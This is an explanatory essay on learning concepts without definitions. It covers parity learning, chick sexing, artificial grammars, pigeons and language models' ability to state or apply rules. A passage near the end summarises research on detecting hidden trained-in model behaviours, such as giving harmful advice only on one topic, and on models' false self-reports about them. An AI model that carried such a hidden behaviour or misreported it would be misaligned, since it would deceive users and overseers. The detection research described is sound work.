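### Showing the steps

Language model developers do something similar when they train a model on worked solutions as well as final answers. Researchers call the written steps a *chain of thought* and often study its effect on a problem called parity.

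Suppose a light is connected to some of the 100 switches on a panel, and is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. A learner sees random settings of the switches, along with whether the light is on for each, and has to predict the light for new settings. If at least two switches are connected, no single switch gives any clue, because the light is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. Even a guess that gets every connection right except one will predict the light correctly only half the time, so a learner that improves its rule gradually, as neural networks do, cannot tell when it is getting closer.

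Now suppose each example also records whether the count is odd or even after the first connected switch, after the second, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one more switch, so the learner can find the switches one at a time.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports an experiment with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Those trained on the steps and made to write them out solved parity perfectly for inputs of 8 to 256 digits. Those trained only on final answers were right 66 per cent of the time with 8 digits and 50 per cent with more. Another group had to predict the running results during training but answered without writing any steps, and these networks solved parity in 15 of 18 training runs.

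A network may need worked steps to learn a concept but not to apply it. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified network that learns a hidden parity from worked steps. The training then gradually removes the steps until the network gives the answer directly. Someone who saw only the trained network classifying examples without stating a rule might wrongly conclude that it had learned from labelled examples alone.

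Partial or inconsistent steps can help too. As *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) explains, revealing one of the three digits a parity depends on leaves an easier problem with two. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a network learned parities of 50 to 90 digits out of 100. The number of worked examples it needed hardly depended on how many digits mattered if every example took the digits in the same order, but rose almost in proportion to the number of digits if the order varied between examples. Even with varied orders, the network learned better with the steps than without them.

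Parity can still be learned without steps if the labels are correct. Servedio points out that each example amounts to an equation about which switches are connected, and a computer can solve such equations quickly. For 100 switches, a little over 100 random examples are usually enough. If some of the labels are wrong, this method fails, and nobody knows a feasible alternative. Learners that use only averages over many examples can't use the method either, and many researchers think that the usual way of training neural networks has much the same limits.

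*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) finds a large gap between training with and without hints, even for rules that join features with "and". Valiant's robots learn such rules easily by striking out conditions, so a gap of this kind may be due to the training method rather than the concept.

### Whether ordinary concepts are like this

The hardness results are worst-case results, showing that no feasible learner can succeed with *every* formula of a certain size and *every* source of examples. Most formulas of that size may never matter to anyone. Kearns and Valiant prove their results with examples made up entirely of encoded numbers, which they chose because they are hard to learn from.

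Some problems become easier when the examples are less contrived. If all combinations of features are equally likely, an alternative with 20 conditions applies to only about one object in a million, so a learner can ignore it when learning rules like the museum's. Servedio reports that there is a feasible method for learning such rules if the learner can also ask questions. But real features are not independent. For example, nearly everything with a trunk and tusks also has four legs. Neither kind of result directly shows how hard it is to learn "chair".

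A simpler reason to think that everyday concepts are among the easy ones is that children learn most common words without definitions, and a word that nobody could learn this way would probably not stay common for long. Concepts that people pass on in writing don't have to be learnable from examples. The tax authority can give "dependent" a very complicated definition because it publishes that definition, so taxpayers don't have to infer it from other people's tax returns.

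## Evidence from people and animals

A child who has learned "dog" from examples might be following a rule that she can't put into words, or she might have no rule at all. To find out which, psychologists have studied experts who say they don't know how they decide, people who learn made-up categories in the laboratory, and animals, which can't have been told a definition.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers sort chicks by sex soon after hatching, because males eat expensive feed and never lay. A professional sexer squeezes each chick to expose its genitals, looks for about half a second, and sorts about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018) calls this accuracy a riddle. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank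 God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a remark that one sexer heard from a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for a rule behind the skill. Biederman had studied a set of photographs of chicks' genitals on and off for almost twenty years without working out how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each photograph. Carlson circled a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Once Biederman and Shiffrar knew where to look, they saw that the bead usually bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed it was a good guide.

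They tested the rule on 36 students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. Each person sorted 18 photographs, nine of each sex. Those at one university then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions. The page explained how to find the bead and described a male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flat or pointed. All 36 then sorted the photographs again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' full-time experience, also sorted them.

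| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Professionals | 72% correct | (one attempt) |

These results don't show that a minute's reading makes someone a better sexer than a professional. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common types. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the professionals' score would have been 84 per cent and the instructed novices' 90. The professionals were also used to live chicks, whose beads they can press to see the shape more clearly. In one photograph the camera angle made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals called it a male.

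The pattern of mistakes suggests that the professionals were using the bead's shape too. Before the instructions, novices and professionals mostly found different photographs difficult, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82. This is good evidence but not proof, because the difficult photographs mostly showed rare types, and a sexer who compared each chick with chicks she remembered might have misjudged the same photographs.

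Some sexers could also state part of the rule, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but they had not been taught it. All five had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their answers, so none remembered seeing drawings like those in the instructions. Chick sexing therefore supports the claim that people can learn to sort without being given a rule, but sexing ordinary chicks is a poor example of a skill that nobody can put into words.

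The rare types are a better example, because a sexer might well be unable to say how she recognized one. The professionals said they reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months but needed two to six years to learn all the types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so for every 1,000 chicks, a sexer with 95 per cent accuracy would have owed the hatchery $8, while one with 99.4 per cent accuracy would have earned $7.84. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers identify the rare chicks by matching them to types they remember, as exemplar models would predict. One sexer said there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

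Even then, "male chick" has a definition, and the sexers knew it. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. The shape of the bead is only a sign of sex, as grey hair is a sign of being a grandmother. Chick sexing therefore doesn't support the claim that some concepts have no definition. Biederman's twenty years with the photographs also show that an intelligent person's failure to find a rule does not prove that there is none.

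### Learning an artificial grammar

In 1967, the American psychologist Arthur Reber reported experiments in which people learned to sort strings of letters by a rule he had written. He called this "implicit learning". The rule was an *artificial grammar*, which psychologists usually draw as a network of paths with a letter at each step. A string is grammatical if it spells out the letters along a path from the entrance to the exit.

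A simpler grammar of the same kind might have two paths. One produces a T, any number of Ps, another T and a final S. The other produces a V, any number of Xs, another V and a final S. The grammatical strings include TTS, TPTS, TPPTS, VVS, VXVS and VXXVS.

In a typical experiment, people memorize grammatical strings without knowing that there is a grammar. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed complicated rules and asks them to sort new ones. With the simpler grammar, they should accept TPPPTS and reject TPVS. People usually do better than chance, although they can say very little about the rules. Abrams and Reber (1988) describe the learning as unconscious and the resulting knowledge as abstract and rule-governed.

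If they are right, the participants, like English speakers who form plurals correctly, have a rule that they can't state. This would support the second sense of "without a definition", *not statable*, but it would also fit the view that sorting depends on definitions, since the participants would have a definition without knowing it. The experiments can't support the third sense, because the experimenter has a written definition.

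### The objection from fragments

Someone might reject TPVS just because she has never seen the pair PV. She would then know something about letter pairs but nothing about the two paths, and she could probably say that PV looked wrong. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, argued that conscious knowledge of letter pairs was enough to explain people's scores. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings could account for how well they sorted whole strings. In an earlier experiment by Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, people crossed out the part of a string that they thought broke the rules, and did so accurately enough to show that they were aware of some of what they had learned.

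In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John turned this into a general criticism of research on unconscious learning. They set two requirements for any test of awareness. First, the test must cover the knowledge people used to sort. If someone sorts by letter pairs, her failure to describe the grammar doesn't show that her knowledge is unconscious, because she never used the grammar. Second, the test must be as sensitive as the sorting task. Someone with a slight feeling that XV is right may not mention it when an experimenter asks what the rules were, but the same feeling will improve her score when she has to answer yes or no. Shanks and St. John thought that hardly any experiments met both requirements, and that people in them mostly learned fragments or whole examples, not rules.

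According to the fragment theory, the participants do have rules they could state, such as "P can follow T", but these rules don't fully specify the grammar. Someone who knew only which pairs were allowed would accept VXVVS, because every pair in it occurs in one of the six strings above, but neither path produces it.

### Patients with amnesia

People with amnesia remember very little of recent events, so they should do badly at this task if it depends on consciously remembering strings or fragments. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, 1992) compared 13 patients with 14 people without amnesia. The patients sorted new strings just as well as the others, but were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied. They also did worse than the others when the experimenters told them to sort by comparing each new string with the old ones.

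That experiment tested memory for whole strings, so it doesn't answer the objection about fragments. To address it, Knowlton and Squire designed three experiments, reported in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (1996). In the first, 11 patients and 18 controls saw 23 strings for three seconds each and wrote each one down from memory, then repeated the whole task. Five minutes later, they sorted 32 new strings, half of them grammatical, by "gut feeling".

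Knowlton and Squire broke each test string into its pairs and triples of neighbouring letters. XXVXJ, for example, contains the pairs XX, XV, VX and XJ and the triples XXV, XVX and VXJ. They counted how often each fragment had occurred in the studied strings, and chose the test strings so that the grammatical and ungrammatical ones had equally familiar fragments on average. Anyone who relied only on familiarity would have accepted both kinds equally often. The table gives the percentage of each kind that people accepted.

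| Test strings | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, more familiar fragments | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Grammatical, less familiar fragments | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Ungrammatical, more familiar fragments | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Ungrammatical, less familiar fragments | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Both groups accepted more of the grammatical strings than the ungrammatical ones, so they had learned something besides which pairs and triples were familiar. But they were also much more likely to accept an ungrammatical string if it contained familiar fragments. Overall, the controls were right about 61 per cent of the time and the patients about 59 per cent.

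In the second experiment, nine of the patients and 12 new controls studied strings and then had to say which pairs and triples had occurred in them. The controls were right 67.4 per cent of the time and the patients 57.7 per cent. Knowlton and Squire conclude that conscious memory of fragments plays no real part in sorting, since the patients had less of it but had sorted as well as the controls. A critic could answer that the patients still had some of this memory. They did slightly better than guessing on the fragments, as they had on sorting.

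The third experiment changed the letters between study and test. In the simpler grammar, this would be like studying TPTS and then having to accept DGDK, where D replaces T, G replaces P and K replaces S. Remembering fragments doesn't help, because none of the old letters appear. The patients still did better than chance, scoring 54.6 per cent with one pair of grammars and 57.3 per cent with another. Fourteen controls scored 56.1 and 60.7 per cent. Both groups did better when the letters stayed the same.

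Knowlton and Squire suggest that people had unconsciously learned rules about where letters repeat. In the simpler grammar, for instance, the first letter always reappears just before the last one, whatever the letters are. But the effect is small. The patients judged 25 or 26 of 46 strings correctly, when guessing would have given 23. Knowlton and Squire also admit that they cannot easily rule out another explanation, that DGDK reminds people of a particular string such as TPTS, in which case people would be comparing cases and not following a rule.

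### One memory or two

The patients' results suggest that sorting and conscious remembering use separate kinds of memory. But in 1998, the psychologists Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki argued that a single store of remembered cases could produce similar results if amnesia only made the memories less distinct.

The cards from the example of Medin and Schaffer's theory show how this could happen. The learner has seen a small red circle but not a large one, and both belong in the category. Suppose it decides whether it has seen a card before by adding up the card's similarity to everything it remembers. If each difference counts as 0.2, the total is 1.128 for the small red circle and 0.648 for the large one, so the small one seems more familiar. Now suppose its memories are blurred, so that the cards seem more alike and each difference counts as 0.5. Both totals are then 1.875, and the learner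 cannot tell which card it has seen. Its sorting suffers much less. It still puts each card in the category with a probability of 80 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the small circle and 93 per cent for the large one before.

This explanation casts doubt on the claim that people have a separate, unconscious system for learning rules. It is still consistent with the view that recognition doesn't require a definition, because a learner that compares blurred memories isn't applying one.

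Later experiments produced conflicting results. Channon, Shanks and colleagues (2002), in *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?*, used a grammar in which the letter in one position determines the letter in a later position, so they could vary the rule and the familiarity of neighbouring pairs separately. They found no sign that patients or controls had learned the rule. Both groups tended to accept strings with familiar pairs, but the patients were less sensitive to this familiarity than the controls. Meulemans and Van der Linden (2003), in *Implicit learning of complex information in amnesia*, tested nine patients on strings that nobody could sort just by knowing pairs and triples of letters. The patients did as well as the controls on this task, but did worse when they had to produce strings themselves.

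It is also unclear how far such results apply to everyday concepts. In *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994), patients with amnesia learned normally when sorting dot patterns but were severely impaired at sorting paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. People without amnesia remembered the paintings very accurately and the dots only moderately well. Conscious memory may therefore matter more for learning a painter's style, or perhaps what counts as furniture, than for learning the abstract patterns psychologists often use.

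Researchers still disagree about what people can learn without awareness. *The Role of In-Group and Out-Group Facial Feedback in Implicit Rule Learning* (2023) treats it as established that people can learn rules without being aware of them, while *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* (2021) says it is still controversial whether people can learn anything abstract this way.

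Both sides accept that people in these experiments sort strings better than chance without being given the grammar or being able to state it. They disagree about whether something else that people can state, such as a list of familiar pairs, explains their success. Participants' inability to state the grammar is therefore weaker evidence of unstatable knowledge than it seems. The best evidence probably comes from the patients who could sort strings in new letters, though they did only slightly better than chance.

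### Pigeons

An animal that learns a concept cannot have been told the rule. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported in the journal *Science* that they had trained pigeons to recognize photographs of people. They used more than 1,200 slides, about half of which showed at least one person. The people were near or far away, alone or in groups, clothed or naked, and sometimes partly hidden by trees or other objects. Pecking produced food only when there was a person in the picture, and then only some of the time. The pigeons learned to peck faster at slides with people in them, including slides they had not seen before.

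Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons could only have learned "person" from examples and rewards. This supports the *not given* sense more clearly than any experiment with adults, who may form a hypothesis and put it into words while learning. Pigeons can't state any rule, so their inability to state this one doesn't show whether it is hard to put into words.

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) gave pigeons tasks that doctors spend years learning. In the first, four birds looked at microscope images of breast tissue and pecked one coloured button for benign tissue or another for cancer. They got food for correct answers. Each bird trained on 24 images at low magnification, and in 15 days the birds went from guessing to 85 per cent correct.

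Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so these birds might just have memorized which button went with each image. Levenson and colleagues tested this by mixing in 24 new images and giving food for either answer, so that the birds could not learn the right answers during the test. The birds answered correctly for 85 per cent of the new images and 87 per cent of the familiar ones, so they had clearly learned something that applied beyond the examples.

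The pigeons may have relied partly on simple cues, since the cancer samples tended to be darker than the benign ones and the two kinds could also differ in colour. Four other pigeons trained on images in a single colour, with brightness and contrast made as equal as possible. They learned the training images as well as the first group had, but classified only 70 per cent of new ones correctly. So colour and brightness helped, but the birds could manage without them by using the texture or structure of the tissue. The benign image that the birds trained in full colour found hardest was densely packed with cells, like many of the cancers, which also fits the idea that pigeons sort by similarity.

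In the second task, four other pigeons searched breast X-rays for tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. Late in testing, they correctly judged 84 per cent of the familiar images and 72 per cent of the new ones.

The third task was to tell cancerous lumps from benign ones in X-rays. Radiologists had scored about 80 per cent on these images. After 80 days of training, two of the four pigeons also scored about 80 per cent on their training images, and the other two about 60. But even the two best birds had only memorized the pictures. On the first day with new images, the group scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and over the next four days it scored 44 per cent.

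If Levenson and colleagues had tested those two birds only on familiar images, the birds would have seemed nearly as competent as the ones that had learned to recognize cancer in tissue. They had learned something like a list of the 20 X-rays they had studied, which didn't help them classify any others. When a learner can't explain how it sorts examples, testing it on new ones is the only way to find out whether it has learned the concept.

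Despite the pigeons' failure, cancerous lumps may have a visible feature in common that a short rule could describe. Levenson and colleagues say that a spiky, star-shaped outline can be a sign of cancer, and that the birds never learned to use it. The novices who looked at photographs of chicks had a similar problem until they read instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, but nobody can give pigeons such instructions.

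## Evidence from AI systems that can sort but not say, or say but not sort

Levenson's pigeons could not explain how they recognized cancer, and image classifiers return only a label. A language model can both sort examples and write about how it sorts them, so researchers can test whether a model that sorts well can also state a correct rule, and whether one that states a correct rule can sort by it.

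### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for decades without noticing that they revealed a patient's sex. Given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, the network rated the man's as more likely to be male about 97 per cent of the time.

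The network had no output that described the features it used. Poplin and colleagues made maps of the parts of each photograph that most affected its answer, such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps didn't show which features of those parts mattered. In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues used similar maps from another network to write down 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Five held up on new photographs. For example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers taught these differences to a group of ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's before and did clearly better afterwards.

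Something similar happened with chick sexing, where people found a rule for a skill that had seemed inexplicable. The five differences are real, but that doesn't prove the network relied on them.

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could tell patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. Radiologists can't do this. Differences in body mass, breast density and disease explained little of the networks' success, and the networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that people could see hardly any anatomy in them. In 2024, William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects such predictions, which partly explains the result. The networks may therefore have learned something about equipment and routines as well as bodies, much as the network in the tank story learned about the weather. Whatever the cues are, they are only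 signs of recorded race, which depends on the patient's answer on a form.

### Asking a language model for its rule

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave language models strings of five words, each string labelled true or false according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Several rules usually fit a set of ordinary strings, so they also used altered ones, such as a string with "DOG" in capitals to test whether a rule about "dog" depends on capitalization. If a model stated an unexpected rule that matched its own answers just as well, they accepted it.

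In one experiment, the models could read the labelled strings in the prompt while they answered. The researchers asked each model to state the three rules it had sorted by most accurately. GPT-4 stated a correct rule 72 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did so 7 per cent of the time, although it sorted even the altered strings with almost 90 per cent accuracy.

The other experiment used fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's connections. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 could sort by ten of the rules with more than 90 per cent accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. The researchers then asked it for the rule 200 times, and it never gave a correct one. After they trained it further on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules. It did better when it chose between two possible rules, though for several rules it was no more accurate than guessing.

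The fine-tuned GPT-3 resembles an English speaker who forms plurals correctly but can't say how. But sorting well doesn't prove it used the rule the researchers had in mind. Sherburn and colleagues point out that it might have used the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a word they made up, and no test without that word would reveal the difference.

GPT-4's success is also open to interpretation, because the rule it writes may have played no part in its sorting. When the examples are in the prompt, a model can work out a rule by rereading them, as could someone who hadn't done the sorting. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to get a correct rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment by Honovich and colleagues in which language models wrote an instruction to fit a set of examples. The researchers judged each instruction by carrying it out on new inputs,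 which tests whether the instruction is right but not whether it describes how the model works.

Stating a rule and using it seem to go together more closely in people than in AI models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested both abilities in text games whose rules the player has to work out. The correlation between how well the rules were stated and how efficiently the game was played was 0.54 across 48 combinations of models and tasks, and 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by retrieving similar examples they had already seen, without working out the rule.

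### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can also give a correct answer and state a rule that fits the examples but isn't the one the puzzle's designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles that test 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

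Three models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, and had to give both the new grid and the rule. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, got 76 per cent of the grids right when it could run computer programs, compared with 73 per cent for people. But for about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids, the rule it gave either missed the intended concept or didn't fit the examples, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

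In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples, but it relied on arbitrary colour numbers and gave a wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed choosing the second smallest of the least common numbers, which happened to give the right colour.

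These rules are like the guest's red cushions, which identify every chair in one house. The problem was that the examples fitted more than one rule. The models did state the rules they were using, since the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

The comparison with people is not quite even, because people saw coloured pictures instead of numbers. They might have found the same shortcuts if they had seen a table of numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify the rules people gave for about 19 per cent of their correct grids.

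### Describing trained-in behaviour

Later work suggests that GPT-3's complete failure after fine-tuning is not typical of newer models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes two of the main findings. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can work out a hidden fact from evidence scattered across its training data. In one experiment, a model trained on the distances from an unnamed city to other cities could then say that the city was Paris. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can describe behaviour it has learned from examples. For instance, a model they trained to choose the riskier of two options described its attitude to risk as bold, although no training example contained such a description.

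This ability requires little change to the model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible version of a standard add-on, is enough to produce it. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity also had the full effect on behaviour. But different kinds of behaviour involved different patterns, so the study did not find a general faculty of self-description.

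Some apparent self-knowledge has a simple explanation. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer ordinary questions with words from a list of 50 random labels. When asked "What will my first word likely be?", the model could often give the right label, although it had never seen that question in training. It had learned to respond to prompts with those labels, so it could answer this one correctly without knowing anything about itself. This explanation works less well for the model that called itself bold, because that model had learned to choose options, not to say "bold".

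*Looking Inward* (2024) used a stricter test. The researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour and trained other models on the same information about it. The model predicted itself better than the others did, and when the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is evidence that it was using something besides the information the other models had.

Even so, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' descriptions of their own learned behaviour unreliable when the models haven't been trained to give them, and proposes a way to improve them. Researchers make many versions of a model, give each a different known behaviour, and train an adapter that helps all of them describe what they learned. They can then attach the adapter to a version whose behaviour they don't know. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026)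 gives a typical exchange in which the researcher asks how the model's behaviour changed, and the model replies that it became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion.

These reports can be false. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested seven hidden behaviours, such as giving harmful advice only on a particular topic. With the introspection adapter, models described some of these behaviours but consistently reported the wrong behaviour for others. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the number of false reports.

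*Introspection Adapters* also leaves open whether the adapter gives a model access to its own workings in any strict sense. The adapter may work more like Biederman and Shiffrar, who found a rule for chick sexing from the outside, than like a chick sexer describing her own method.

### Correct definitions, wrong answers

When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases "potemkins", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Russia.

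The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether something was an example, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

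| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed between "yes" and "no" would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the figure to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. They didn't double the rates for producing and editing examples. The models therefore classified correctly nearly three-quarters of the time and did worse at the other two tasks, even though the reported rate for classifying is higher. "Say but not sort" is too strong a description of models that sort this well, but they still made far more mistakes than we would expect from their definitions.

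### Whether people who can define can also apply

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a well-chosen question will reveal it. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get at least one wrong. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and it could then answer the same questions correctly.

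The experiment treats a correct definition as a keystone, which assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it. The case of grandmothers shows that people who know a definition don't always sort by it, although they can usually return to it when challenged. Producing examples is a bigger problem for the assumption, because many people can explain that a Shakespearean sonnet is in iambic pentameter but couldn't write a line of it, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know what a sonnet is.

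Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks might be too hard for people, and judged from examples of the models' mistakes that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make them. But they did not report giving the same tasks to people. Specialists had to mark some of the tasks, including behavioural scientists who looked for psychological biases in 40 posts from an internet forum. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of the failure rate is peculiar to language models.

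They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. This helped only a little in identifying models that would answer ten more questions correctly.

To test whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether what it had written was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11 per cent of the time on average across nine models. The rate ranged from less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to about 32 per cent for GPT-4o.

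But o3-mini did much worse on another test. It wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and marked its own answers, some of which the researchers had asked it to make slightly wrong. Its marks were wrong about a third of the time. That figure includes any mistake in answering or marking, even slips unrelated to the concept, so it is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a contradiction about a single example.

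### When someone else supplies the definition

A definition in the prompt might control a model's sorting even if the model's own definition doesn't. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested this by giving four models definitions that conflicted with the labels' ordinary meanings. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers swapped the definitions, so that "neutral" might have the definition of "contradiction", and compared the results with those for the correct definitions.

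The researchers scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the task about sentences, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 with swapped ones. The researchers seem to have marked its answers by the usual meanings of the labels. If so, GPT-4 mostly ignored the swapped definitions. The three labels were equally common, so a model that followed every swapped definition would have been right at most about a third of the time and scored about 0 or less.

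When the models sorted posts about mental health into categories such as "spiritual and emotional" well-being, GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The supplied definitions apparently made more difference there, perhaps because the model's own understanding of the labels was less settled. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude in their summary that models often rely on their own understanding of a label, especially in general tasks, but in discussing the swapped definitions they conclude that models generally give priority to the prompt. The scores for the sentence task fit the summary better.

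In another experiment, the researchers rewrote definitions rather than swapping them. For example, they defined "contradiction" as a case where one sentence must be true if the other is. GPT-4 declined to answer. LLaMA-3 scored only 0.08 with the rewritten definitions, compared with 0.36 with the correct ones, so the definitions clearly affected its answers. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored 0.22 with the rewritten definitions and 0.23 with the correct ones, which suggests they hardly affected its answers. All four models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

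A related skill is recognizing a correct definition. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by either deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, or replacing words with similar but wrong ones. They expected models to accept the correct definitions easily and have trouble spotting the false ones.

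Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected 63 per cent of the false ones. The other models accepted only 16.3 to 37.8 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected about 90 to 96 per cent of the false ones. A model that rejects nearly everything will reject most false definitions even if it can't tell them from correct ones. Each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of definition was between 56 and 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

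This may not measure an understanding of the terms. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print contains a question about whether "this technical definition" is correct, followed by the definition, but has no place for the term being defined. If the models weren't given the term, they had to guess what was being defined, and rejecting the definition would often have been reasonable. A definition can also be correct without matching the standard's wording. In 62 per cent of the sampled cases where GPT-5.2 used extended reasoning and rejected a correct definition, the researchers found its criticism accurate but too strict.

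GPT-5.2 also sometimes accepted a false definition because it had learned the right one. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The false version left out the quoted words. GPT-5.2 restored them when it paraphrased the definition, then judged the incomplete version correct. A person who knows a subject well can easily overlook a missing phrase in the same way.

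### Puzzles that newer models can solve

ARC puzzles, which have the same form as those in ConceptARC, make a cleaner test because the model has to learn a new rule from examples and can't recite a familiar definition. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the test of Mancoridis and colleagues to 400 of these puzzles and gave it to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To define a rule, a model had to write a program that carried it out. It also had to say which of five pairs of grids followed the rule, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

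The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but completed all five tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent. No model completed all five tasks for more than 8 per cent of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. To see whether varying the task exposed more failures than repeating it, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once 25.5 per cent of the time when it attempted each of the five tasks once, and 20.2 per cent of the time when it attempted the same task five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without changing the task. When the researchers left out the task of making a new pair, the figures were nearly the same, at 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

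So on these puzzles, GPT-5.4 seems to have been generally unreliable more than specifically unable to apply rules it could state. Each task took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, whereas a person who had written the rule down could have looked at their notes.

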